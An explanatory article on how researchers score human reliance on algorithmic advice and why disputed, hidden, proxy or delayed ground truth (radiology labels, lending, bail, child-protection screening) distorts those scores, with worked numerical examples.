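# Evaluating algorithmic advice when the right answer is disputed, hidden or delayed

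## How laboratory studies score reliance on advice

Algorithmic advice is a prediction, score or recommendation from a computer model that a person sees before making the final decision. For example, a radiologist may see a model's reading of a scan, a loan officer may see a credit score, and a judge may see an estimate of the chance that police will arrest a defendant again. Reliance is how closely the person's decision follows the advice, and an override is a decision that departs from it.

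Researchers study reliance mostly through experiments, usually to find out whether people follow advice when they should. To judge this, they need a ground truth, which is the answer they treat as correct when they score the advice and the decisions. In a laboratory it generally comes with the materials, because someone has already counted the objects or labelled the images. At work it is often missing, since specialists may disagree about a scan, a refused loan leaves no record of repayment, and years may pass before anyone can tell how a child has fared.

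### The standard experiment

Most studies of reliance use the judge-advisor system, a design that psychologists developed in the 1990s. The participant answers a question, sees the advice, and answers the same question again. The first answer lets researchers distinguish participants who took the advice from those who already held that view.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ran a simple version. They showed 202 people a photograph of a person and asked them to guess the person's weight. Everyone then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, which was nearly perfect, since the true figure was 164. Some participants read that the number came from an algorithm and others that it came from people in an earlier study. An accurate second guess earned entry to a raffle for ten dollars. The researchers measured reliance as *weight on advice*:

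weight on advice = (second answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A participant who first guesses 143 pounds, receives advice of 163, and then guesses 153 has moved halfway to the advice, a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. The average weight was 0.45 when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from a human.

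Logg and colleagues called this pattern algorithm appreciation, in which people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from other people. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than a human's. The term comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), whose experiments concerned people who had just seen an algorithm make a mistake. These early findings are only historical background when it comes to present AI systems. The "algorithm" in the weight-guessing task, for instance, was an average of 415 people's guesses.

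Weight on advice measures how far people moved towards the advice, but researchers also need to know how good the advice was to judge whether people were right to move. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, asked participants how many people were in photographs of crowds. In the first two experiments, the advice was always the true count, as recorded by the publisher of the photographs, so any movement towards it was an improvement. In the third, the advice on half of the questions was double the true count. Participants gave this bad advice less weight, by about 11 percentage points when it was labelled as coming from a crowd of peers and by more than 14 when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The researchers could show that people partly told good advice from bad only because they knew the true counts and had deliberately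 made some of the advice wrong.

### Four outcomes and two ratios

Appropriate reliance means following advice when one should and overriding it otherwise. In most laboratory studies, one should follow advice that matches the ground truth and override advice that does not. Over-reliance is then following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned this into a scoring system for questions with discrete answers, such as whether a review is genuine or fake. They score only cases where the person's first answer differs from the advice, which leaves four possible outcomes.

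| First answer | Advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first answer | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |

Two ratios summarise the outcomes over many cases:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

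relative self-reliance = first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both run from 0 to 1. A person who always copies the advice scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and a person who never changes an answer scores the reverse. To do well on both, a person has to tell right advice from wrong.

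The scheme leaves out every case in which the person and the advice agreed from the start. If someone gives an answer, sees the model give the same one and then repeats it, researchers cannot tell from the data whether the person relied on the model or on their own judgment. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that "reliance" is the right word when someone abandons an answer that the model has just confirmed.

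Their own experiment used hotel reviews. Paid crowd-workers had written 400 of the reviews in the dataset as fakes, so the correct label for each was certain. Two hundred participants each judged 16 reviews before and after seeing a text classifier's verdict, and earned 12 cents for every correct decision. The classifier labelled 86% of reviews correctly in general, but the researchers chose 16 of which it labelled only half correctly, to ensure that participants received bad advice. Participants who saw only the verdict switched to right advice in 29.59% of the cases where they should have (relative AI reliance) and kept their own correct answer against wrong advice in 71.87% (relative self-reliance). A second group also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the classifier. Their relative AI reliance was 38.87%, a borderline significant difference, and their relative self-reliance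 was 69.45%, too close to the first group's figure to count as a change.

Later experiments show why a single score is not enough. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed the model's main features. They also lowered relative self-reliance by somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. Participants followed the model more, whether it was right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about equally often with explanations (37.7% of the time) and without them (40.0%), and the analysis showed no evidence that the explanations helped them tell correct advice from incorrect.

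### A worked example

Suppose a person answers each of 100 yes-or-no questions twice, once before and once after seeing a model's advice, and keeps the first answer whenever the advice agrees with it.

| First answer | Advice | Cases | What the person does | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps the answer | 60 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches in 12, holds in 8 | 12 |
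| Right | Wrong | 10 | Holds in 7, switches in 3 | 7 |

Relative AI reliance is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.60, and relative self-reliance is 7 ÷ 10, or 0.70. The person alone was right in 60 + 10 cases (70%), and the advice was right in 60 + 20 (80%). The final answers were right in 60 + 12 + 7 cases (79%).

The advice therefore helped a good deal, but the person would have done slightly better by copying it every time. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for final decisions that are more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone. The person's final accuracy of 79% does not meet that standard. The participants in their hotel experiment did not meet it either, since their accuracy did not change significantly after they saw the advice. The best possible result in the example is 90%, because in ten cases both the person and the model were wrong and choosing between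 them could not help.

Final accuracy depends on both the ratios and the number of cases each one covers. In this example, it equals 60 + 20 × relative AI reliance + 10 × relative self-reliance, in percentage points. An increase of 0.1 in relative AI reliance therefore adds two points, while the same increase in relative self-reliance adds one. With a less accurate model, relative self-reliance could have had the larger effect. If a paper reports the two ratios without the number of cases behind each, readers cannot work out how much the advice helped.

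The over-reliance rate depends on which cases are counted. An older approach counts every case with wrong advice, including those in which the person had already made the same mistake. In the example, the final answer matched the wrong advice in 13 of 20 such cases, so over-reliance is 65%. The newer approach counts only the ten cases in which the person started out right, and over-reliance falls to 3 in 10, or 30%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Ten used the older approach, ten used the newer one, and two used a third scheme. Readers comparing over-reliance rates across papers therefore need to check which cases each paper counted.

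In the example, the person and the model disagreed 30 times, and the person went with the model in 15 of those cases, a rate of one half. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines this rate as the level of reliance. Anyone with a log of first answers, advice and final decisions can compute it without knowing the correct answers, but they need the correct answers to judge whether one half is too much or too little.

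### Four assumptions

Five errors in an answer key of a hundred labels can reverse the result. Suppose the key was wrong in five of the eight cases where the person was scored as wrongly rejecting the advice, and the person was right. Those five cases move from the row where only the advice was right to the row where only the person was right. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both become 12 ÷ 15, or 0.80. The person alone now scores 75%, the advice 75% and the final answers 84%, so the person passes the test of beating both without having done anything differently.

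This kind of scoring assumes that each case has one right answer, that the experimenter knows it, that the participant's decision does not affect it, and that it is available now.

Counting and weighing tasks have one right answer, but many questions on which people seek advice may not. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, cites personal and moral advice as areas that may have no single objectively correct answer. For such questions, "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" have no settled meaning, although people can still choose to follow the advice or not.

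An answer may also exist without the experimenter having access to it. A defendant either went on to commit a crime or did not, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) lists true criminal behaviour as fundamentally unobservable, and courts have only records of arrests. Laboratory researchers avoid this problem by choosing questions whose answers they know, but for some purposes that is not enough. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, agree that a study evaluating decisions needs an identifiable ground truth. They add that researchers can call a decision flawed only if they gave participants enough information to work out the best choice, including how their answers would be scored. Taking an umbrella because rain is likely is not a bad decision, even if the day turns out dry.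 Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about people's shortcomings, only 10 met this standard in at least one of their conditions.

The assumption that a decision doesn't affect the right answer holds whenever the question is about something already fixed, such as the number of people in a photograph. It doesn't hold for a loan officer's decision, because an applicant who is refused a loan can neither repay it nor default.

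Because the right answer is available promptly, researchers can pay people for accuracy at the end of a session. They can also control outcome feedback, meaning information about how a case turned out. Schemmer and colleagues told participants whether they had been right on two practice reviews, then gave no feedback on the 16 that counted. Someone who decides real cases may get no feedback for years. Even when laboratory tasks involve forecasting, the wait tends to be short. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues had people predict the following week's ranking of popular songs.

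### How many experiments share these assumptions

The most direct count of how often experiments simplify real decisions comes from *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). The team started from an earlier review of more than a hundred experiments on algorithm-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021, added papers from 2022 and recent preprints, and kept the 72 that gave predictions as advice. They then compared each design with a causal diagram of how real decisions produce data. Sixty-six of the 72, about 92%, shared three simplifications. The experimenters treated the proxy (the recorded variable used for scoring) as identical to the target outcome (what the decision-maker cares about), gave the person and the model the same information, and used outcomes that did not depend on the decision.

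These three partly overlap with the four assumptions. Equating proxy with target means assuming that the experimenter knows the right answer. Keeping outcomes independent of decisions is on both lists. Delay is not on the review's list. Equal information is an extra condition, and it affects how to interpret an override. A social worker who has listened to a caller describe a family may know things that are not in any model's data, so overriding the advice may be sensible. That reason for an override cannot arise in an experiment where everyone sees the same facts.

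The other six experiments each departed from this setup in one way. In two studies of house prices, people and the model had different information. One study examined measurement error in judgments of whether online comments are toxic, and another examined biased selection in hiring. Two used judicial decisions in which people cared about more than the predicted risk. None of the 72 experiments varied whether the decision changed the outcome, although nearly every doctor, lender or judge who receives such advice makes decisions that do.

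That count ends in 2022, and later reviews address different questions. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) collected 274 randomized trials from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Of these, 206, about three quarters, were set in a laboratory or built on written case descriptions, and 68 were set in the field, so the laboratory remains the usual place to test advice. More than half of the trials concerned medicine. Only 51 examined whether the effect of the advice changed as people got used to it or lasted after they stopped receiving it. An AI tool did the searching and first extraction, and one author corrected the results, so the exact figures should be treated as approximate. They also can't update the 92%, because a laboratory trial may use labels that specialists dispute, and a field trial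 may measure something that everyone agrees on.

The smaller review, by Raees and Papangelis, focuses on experiments that measure appropriate reliance. Of the 22, 20 had participants answer both before and after the advice, 20 recruited lay people or crowd-workers, and 7 simulated the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) is a typical recent example. Its 46 participants decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The researchers generated the symptoms from medical websites and assigned each patient exactly one correct diagnosis, so they could easily compute both ratios.

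Some researchers have begun to choose harder tasks on purpose. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) had participants work with AI on a data-science problem taken from a real job application. The task was to predict which employees would leave a company, but the dataset did not record who had left, so participants had to construct that outcome before they could predict it. A recurring danger was that the AI agent would construct the outcome from the same variables it then used to predict it. The resulting model's reported accuracy of about 90% or more was meaningless because of this circularity, and participants could spot the problem only if they understood how the outcome had been constructed.

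A jellybean-counting experiment from the review by Guerdan and colleagues is a simple case. The researchers tested whether people made better use of a model's estimate if it appeared after a delay, and all four assumptions hold. Several of these assumptions tend to fail together in the settings where organisations most want advice.

| Task | Is there one right answer? | Does the experimenter know it? | Is it unaffected by the decision? | Is it available now? |
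|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jellybean counting | Yes, the number in the jar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiology | Usually, though specialists dispute borderline findings | In part: a biopsy settles some cases and a panel's opinion stands in for others | Disease present at the scan is; later health is not | Sometimes; follow-up can take months or years |
| Lending | Yes for default on a given loan, less clearly for "creditworthiness" | Only for approved loans | No: a refused applicant has nothing to repay | No, repayment takes months or years |
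| Bail | Yes in principle: the person offends or does not | No: courts see arrests, and only of people they released | No: detention removes most chances to offend | No, courts often track re-arrest for two years |
| Child protection | Disputable: people differ over what counts as neglect | No: agencies record new reports and foster placements in place of harm | No: an investigation may prevent the harm | No, harm may emerge over years |

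## When experts disagree about the right answer

Anyone can check a jellybean count, but reading a chest X-ray takes training, and trained readers often reach different conclusions about the same image. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites disagreement rates of roughly 30–40% across radiology. To score advice on such images, researchers need a reference label for each one (the answer recorded as ground truth), so they have to decide whose reading to record.

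### How reference labels are made

The easiest label to obtain is one expert's judgment, often the diagnosis already in a patient's record. It records what that expert concluded from the information available, but not whether a colleague would have agreed or whether the same expert would give the same answer a month later. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn against treating a single opinion as certainty in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*. With only one label per case, evaluators can't measure any disagreement that may exist.

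When several experts give numerical answers, researchers can average them. Averaging cancels mistakes in opposite directions, but not mistakes that all the experts share. If three radiologists all learned from a chart that overstates bone age by six months, their average estimate of a child's bone age will also be six months too high.

When experts assign cases to categories, the usual way to settle disagreements is a majority vote, which discards how close the vote was. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) gives the example of bone marrow slides, where a cell that experts found borderline gets the same definite label as an obvious one. Merging slides from several hospitals also hides any differences in how each hospital classifies such cells. A model with 94% accuracy on these labels matches them 94% of the time, which doesn't show that it is clinically right 94%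 of the time.

In a consensus procedure, the experts discuss a case until they agree. Discussion helps catch oversights, because one reader can point to a shadow that another missed. But a junior reader may also defer to a senior one, and the final label doesn't show whether that happened.

Adjudication sends disputed cases to another reviewer. Elangovan and colleagues count the adjudicator's answer as one more opinion, since a different adjudicator might have decided the other way. What adjudication can settle depends on what the reviewer checks. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), which deals with factual errors in AI-written medical answers, uses both fact-checkers and medical experts. The fact-checkers can determine whether a passage contradicts authoritative published sources, while the medical experts contribute professional judgment.

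A later test, such as a biopsy, provides evidence that the original readers did not have. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023), in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, point out that most patients never have a biopsy, so developers cannot label a whole population this way. Those who do have one are mostly patients whose scans already worried a doctor. Biopsies also need interpreting. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% agreement overall, but only 48% on atypia, a borderline finding of abnormal cells. A biopsy is therefore much better at settling the diagnosis of a clear cancer than of a borderline case.

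Every method also requires someone to choose the categories. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, describe a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. Its developers regrouped the same pixels into five broader types and trained a new model, which was 92% accurate. Neither set of labels is wrong, and which one is useful depends on what a mission planner needs to distinguish. In another example, the compilers of a well-known mushroom dataset put every species of unknown edibility in the "poisonous" class, so the dataset no longer shows which species those were.

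### Five imaging tools in one hospital

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, who wrote about biopsies, watched a hospital run into these problems. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021) covers their 11 months, from January to November 2019, in the radiology department of a large American hospital that they call Urbanside. They followed 23 managers, most of whom also read scans, as the managers decided whether to adopt AI tools. They observed 31 evaluation meetings, held 22 formal interviews, and read more than 150 articles on diagnostic AI.

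The managers had become interested in five tools because of their reported accuracy, usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC). For a tool that separates diseased from healthy images, the AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The brain tumour tool had a similar score for how well its outlines overlapped with an expert's.

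Once the reported scores had satisfied them, the managers ran pilots on the hospital's own images. Each pilot needed its own labels.

| Tool and task | Reported score | Developers' labels | Hospital's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
| Triage of chest X-rays | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for one | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists, with one disease redefined as normal |
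| Outlines of three brain tumour regions on MRI | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 | An outline by one of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | Outlines by one senior neuroradiologist |
| Cancer on a mammogram | 0.93, which was 0.11 above radiologists | Biopsy within 120 days | Mostly one radiologist's reading |
| Cancer on a breast ultrasound | 0.88, about 0.05 above experts | Biopsy, or a physician's diagnosis at one year | Biopsy or three-month follow-up for some, one radiologist's reading for most |

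The managers redefined cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The chest tool was meant to move urgent cases up the queue, and the new definition changed how many it would move. So when an X-ray showed only an enlarged heart, the hospital's right answer was the opposite of the developers'.

All five tools disappointed the managers. When they projected the brain tumour tool's output on a screen, they saw that it had marked half the scalp as tumour and missed important parts of the real tumour. They looked for an explanation and eventually displayed an outline drawn by their own expert, which was patchy in the middle. In the debate that followed, they described very different ways of outlining the same tumour, and one manager concluded that the expert's outline met the department's protocol but that the protocol might not be good. The bone age pilot led to similar doubts, and a manager admitted to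 having no idea how often the department's experts agreed with each other or with their own earlier readings.

Three of the tools nevertheless moved towards adoption. A manager thought the existing way of measuring brain tumours was so bad that almost anything would be an improvement. Bone age also lacked a settled standard, and the managers hoped the tool would save time. They accepted false alarms from the chest tool as long as it did not miss urgent cases. The two breast cancer tools stalled, although biopsies gave their task the most reliable check.

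### Know-what and know-how

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the experience with an old distinction between two parts of expertise. Know-what is the part people can write down, such as the diagnosis attached to an image, and know-how is the practical skill that produces the diagnosis. For example, a radiologist compares the new scan with earlier ones, considers the patient's age and history, orders another kind of image or phones a colleague. Labels and AUC scores record only know-what. But when a patient sues over a missed diagnosis, radiologists defend themselves by showing that they followed proper practice.

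The mammography tool shows why this might matter. The managers found that radiologists in the developers' study had each judged a single image without seeing the patient's earlier ones. The developers wanted people and the tool to have the same information, but the managers regarded reading without prior images as malpractice. The paper's text treats these readings as the labels, but its summary table lists biopsy results instead. Biopsies may have supplied the labels, and the radiologists the human scores that the tool beat. In that case, the missing images would make the comparison unfair but would not affect the tool's own score of 0.93.

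Know-how also deserves some scepticism. Careful practice is valuable mainly because it leads to better answers, and a tool could reach equally good answers in a different way. Researchers can check whether it does when they have biopsy results. For tumour outlines, which have no outside test, good practice may be all the evidence of quality that experts can offer, and it shows only that they were careful.

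### Other explanations for the poor pilots

The study shows convincingly that the labels were less certain than the managers had assumed, because the researchers watched the managers discover this. It offers weaker evidence that the labels, or the know-how missing from them, caused the poor results. The paper reports the developers' scores but none from the pilots, so readers can't tell how far each tool's score fell. Several other explanations each fit the results of at least one tool.

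Some tools may have been weak, or weak on this hospital's scans. No convention for outlining a brain tumour includes the scalp, so including it is an error regardless of whose labels are right. The managers contrasted the clean research images used to develop the tool with the messier ones they saw in practice. Such differences can greatly reduce a model's performance. Högberg and colleagues cite a case in which undocumented processing had made a public MRI dataset artificially easy, and a model's performance dropped by 47% on newly collected scans.

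A change of patients could also have played a part, especially for the bone age tool, which its developers had tested only in their own hospital. Hospitals also use different atlases to estimate bone age, which radiologists do by matching an X-ray to the closest picture in the atlas. A tool could reproduce one atlas perfectly and still disagree with radiologists who use another. The conflict between the two written standards would explain that disagreement without any appeal to unwritten skill.

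The ultrasound tool fits the paper's account better. It judged a lesion from two cropped images, and managers complained that it ignored important clinical facts. But developers could fix part of this problem too by giving the model more information.

Selection may also have contributed. The brain and chest tools came from winners of international competitions, and winning scores are usually partly due to luck. Such tools would tend to do worse on a second test even if the patients, scanners and labelling rules stayed the same.

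Finally, the pilots may have been flawed. For both breast cancer tools, the hospital relied mostly on one radiologist's reading, a weaker standard than the developers' own, which could make a good tool look mediocre.

Exchanging labellers could separate these explanations. The hospital's radiologists could label a sample of the developers' images, and the developers' experts could label a sample of the hospital's. If a tool did badly on the hospital's images under both sets of labels, the cause would more likely be the images or patients, whereas if it did badly only under the hospital's labels, the cause would more likely be the labelling. The paper describes no such comparison.

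The tools are now outdated, since they date from 2019 and most were small image-recognition networks. But developers still rely on expert labels, and research from 2026 finds the same difficulty in tests of much newer models.

### How label errors distort accuracy

Suppose a tool answers yes-or-no questions with true accuracy *a*, and a share *e* of the labels is wrong. Suppose also that the tool's mistakes and the labellers' mistakes are independent, so a case that fools one is no more likely to fool the other. The tool matches the label when both are right or when both are wrong:

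measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a hospital tested a tool that is right 95% of the time against labels that are wrong 10% of the time, the tool's measured accuracy would be 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. The label errors alone would cause this drop from 95% to 86%, and they would lower a flawless tool's score to 90%.

Independent label errors also make good and bad tools look more alike. A tool with 85% true accuracy would score 78% on the same labels, so a real gap of ten points shrinks to eight. The measured gap equals the real gap multiplied by 1 − 2e, where e is the share of labels that are wrong, so it vanishes when half the labels are wrong.

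Label errors are often not independent, though. A model trained on experts' labels can learn their mistakes, and if similar experts also label the test cases, it earns credit for repeating them. Let *s* be the share of all cases in which the model and the label are both wrong. Then:

measured accuracy = a − e + 2s

A model that is wrong in 15 of 100 cases, including all ten in which the label is wrong, has a true accuracy of 85% but matches the label in 95 cases. The better tool, with 95% true accuracy and independent errors, scores only 86%, so the test ranks the two in the wrong order. By this formula, a model scores above its true accuracy whenever it repeats more than half of the labellers' errors.

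Elangovan and colleagues studied labels set by majority vote. In their model, if a proportion *p* of experts chose the majority answer, another equally skilled expert will choose it with probability *p*. A radiologist as skilled as the panel should therefore score about 60% on cases where the panel split three to two, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

They tested the prediction on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled, and scored three other radiologists against the majority label. Average accuracy was 0.95 where the panel agreed almost completely and 0.63 where it split three to two. The weaknesses of AI models were also harder to see on the disputed cases. The comparison used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real findings a reader catches with the share of the reader's positive calls that are correct. For support devices, such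 as tubes and pacemakers, the radiologists scored 0.98 on the high-agreement cases, more than 0.22 above GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. On the three-to-two cases the radiologists fell to 0.72, while the models tested stayed at about 0.76.

Pooling all the cases can make such a model look as good as an expert. Earlier studies had reported expert-level performance on this dataset, with F1 scores of 0.60 for a model and 0.62 for radiologists. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. This shows much more clearly whether a model or an expert can match a panel whose members agree, though a unanimous panel can still be wrong.

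### The 100 cases under a second panel

Label changes also affect measures of reliance. In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no questions, the person switched to right advice in 12 cases. Suppose a second panel reverses the labels in five of those 12. The person's first answer is then right in those five cases and the advice is wrong, so switching to the advice counts as over-reliance instead of correct reliance.

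| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60 | 7 ÷ 15 = 0.47 |
| Relative self-reliance | 7 ÷ 10 = 0.70 | 7 ÷ 15 = 0.47 |
| Accuracy of the person alone | 70% | 75% |
| Accuracy of the advice | 80% | 75% |
| Accuracy of the final answers | 79% | 74% |

The person's behavior was the same under both sets of labels, but the advice raised their accuracy by nine points under the first panel's labels and lowered it by one point under the second panel's. Both ratios fell below one half under the second set, so a researcher who had only those labels might conclude that this person was bad at telling right advice from wrong. When the five doubtful labels were instead among the cases where the person had rejected the advice, correcting them raised both ratios to 0.80.

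Which labels are doubtful therefore matters as much as how many. If the second panel had reversed five labels in cases where the person and the model initially agreed, accuracy would have changed but both ratios would have stayed the same. A team that can get only a few second opinions, and cares mainly about these ratios, should get them for cases where the person and the model initially disagreed.

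### Mistakes, missing information and real disagreement

A second panel can overturn a label for several reasons. The original labeller may have been careless, in which case another look will usually resolve the disagreement. The labeller may have lacked important information, such as an earlier scan, and the experts may agree once they all have it. Or careful experts with the same information may still disagree, and then a third or fourth opinion will change how many favour each label without resolving the disagreement. *Beyond Majority Vote* draws a similar distinction between annotators who miss information, enter the wrong value or disagree with others' labels.

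Borgohain and Mariathas tried to find out which of these matters most in HealthBench, a collection of 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, each saying whether an AI answer to a health question met a particular criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. For a subset, a separate group of physicians had marked whether the question lacked needed context or was unclear, and whether the medicine itself was uncertain. Missing context or unclear wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. Medical uncertainty alone made almost no difference, with odds 1.01 times those of cases with no uncertainty.

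That suggests giving labellers more complete cases would help, but it would not remove most of the disagreement, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in it. The physicians' general strictness also explained little. Most of the variation in their grades was specific to the case, and it could reflect momentary lapses as well as considered differences of opinion. To tell the two apart, researchers would need each physician to grade the same case twice.

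Some disagreements come from differences in professional outlook. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated AI responses on mental health. When scoring whether responses kept proper boundaries, one expert gave 92% of them a 2, while another spread scores across 3, 4 and 5. The strict expert had understood the instructions but held a firm view about what an AI must disclaim. Adjudication would have required one of the two experts to give up a clinical philosophy. One of the experts in the study noted that a good response can't be identified by an objective test like a blood test.

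The form of the question can also create or conceal disagreement. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine how researchers check language models that grade other models' output. They distinguish the effect of forcing people to pick one answer when they find several reasonable from careless error and real differences of interpretation. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater may consider more than one rating correct.

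Suppose ten people judge whether a comment is toxic. Two think the only reasonable answer is yes, two think it is no, and six think either answer is reasonable. The vote is eight to two for "not toxic" if those six give the commenter the benefit of the doubt, and eight to two for "toxic" if they prefer to be cautious. The majority label flips even though the opinions are the same, and each time it appears to have solid support.

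Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable, called a "response set". In the example, the response sets would show that eight people accept "toxic" and eight accept "not toxic". Using response sets can change which system a developer chooses. In an experiment on toxic comments, reported in the first version of the paper, the grading model selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by allowing for more than one reasonable answer.

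Högberg and colleagues recommend, more broadly, that developers build more than one ground truth for the same problem and report how the results change. This costs more and will not reveal which set of labels is correct. But Urbanside's managers would have seen from such a report that a score of 0.989 for bone age depended on whose readings the developers had averaged.

### Treating consistent decisions as labels

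Expert panels are expensive, but most organisations already have years of decisions by their own staff. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) proposes using those decisions as labels wherever the experts would have agreed.

The main example is the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. A model gives them the estimated chance that an investigation will end with the child's removal from home. Some children are in danger without needing removal, so a model trained only on removals can miss cases that any experienced worker would investigate.

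The difficulty is that only one worker decides each call, which leaves no direct record of agreement. De-Arteaga and colleagues estimate it in two steps. They train a model to predict the workers' decisions and pick out the cases where it predicts a particular decision with high probability, such as 95%. They then check how much each prediction depends on any single worker. If one person handles most of the night calls, for example, a confident prediction about night calls may only show that this person is consistent. The cases that pass both checks form the consistent set. The combined label is:

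- the workers' decision, for cases in the consistent set
- the recorded outcome, for all other cases

The combined label improves on the recorded outcome if, within the consistent set, the workers' decisions match the true need for help more often than the recorded outcome does.

The researchers tested this with real vital signs from an emergency department and simulated decisions by 20 triage experts. They had defined which patients truly needed priority, so they could score every model against that definition. A model trained on hospital admissions alone had an AUC of about 0.80. A model trained on the combined labels reached about 0.86, even when the simulated experts often misjudged one group of patients. The method was also robust to some kinds of prejudice. When half of the experts turned away every woman, the AUC was still 0.816, because the experts disagreed about women and few of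 those decisions entered the consistent set.

Then the researchers made every simulated expert turn away every woman. With the experts in perfect agreement, the method used their decisions as labels, and the AUC fell from 0.795 to 0.602. This illustrates the main objection to the proposal, which is that experts can agree and be wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that records of past decisions cannot show whether a shared belief is correct. They suggest checking whether the combined labels sharply change how often the model selects people from different groups. In the simulation, the gap between women and men shifted by 0.588 when all the experts turned away every woman, and by 0.104 to 0.210 in the milder scenarios. But a shift can be an improvement if the recorded outcome had put one group at a disadvantage, so someone who knows the field has to judge whether it is.

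The proposal is more convincing as a way to train a model than as a way to score reliance. Workers' consistent decisions can give a model information that the recorded outcome lacks. But if those decisions also serve as the ground truth for scoring, a worker who departs from them is counted as wrong, even when the worker has noticed something that colleagues routinely miss. A model trained on the same decisions would repeat their errors and be scored as correct. To check whether the consensus is right, the county would need independent evidence, which it could get, for instance, by investigating a random sample of the calls that its workers consistently turn away.

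## When the algorithm predicts a substitute for what matters

The model in Allegheny County predicts whether the county will remove a child from home within two years, but the call workers who see its score want to know whether the child is in danger. Removal may be the wrong thing to predict, even though everyone can agree on whether it happened. When radiologists dispute an X-ray, by contrast, they disagree about which label is correct.

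Guerdan and colleagues write Y* for the target outcome and Y for the proxy. Developers need proxies because they can train a model only on recorded outcomes, and no database contains a defendant's true conduct or an applicant's creditworthiness.

### Choosing the outcome and predicting it

Guerdan and colleagues classified experiments using a causal diagram, in which arrows show how one thing influences another. Recorded data about a case, such as earlier reports on a family, influence both the model's prediction and the person's decision, while other information reaches only the person. The decision may then change what happens to the child, which causes separate problems. The arrow relevant here runs from the target, danger to the child, to the proxy, the child's removal. Danger makes removal more likely, but other things affect removal too. Guerdan and colleagues call a systematic difference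 between target and proxy "outcome measurement error".

They divide the building of a model into two steps:

- measurement: stand-in for Y* = a function of recorded data, past decisions and one or more proxies
- prediction: score = a function of the data available at decision time, trained to match the stand-in

One way to do the measurement step is to combine workers' consistent decisions and recorded removals into a single label, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did. Most developers simply use one proxy unchanged, which amounts to assuming, often without saying so, that Y and Y* are the same.

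Developers usually test a model on held-out cases, which they set aside during training. This tests only how well the model predicts the proxy, because the held-out cases are labelled with the same proxy as the training cases. A model could predict removal correctly for 90% of new families whether removal was closely related to danger or hardly at all. Collecting ten times as many removal records might improve the prediction, but it would not make removal a better measure of danger.

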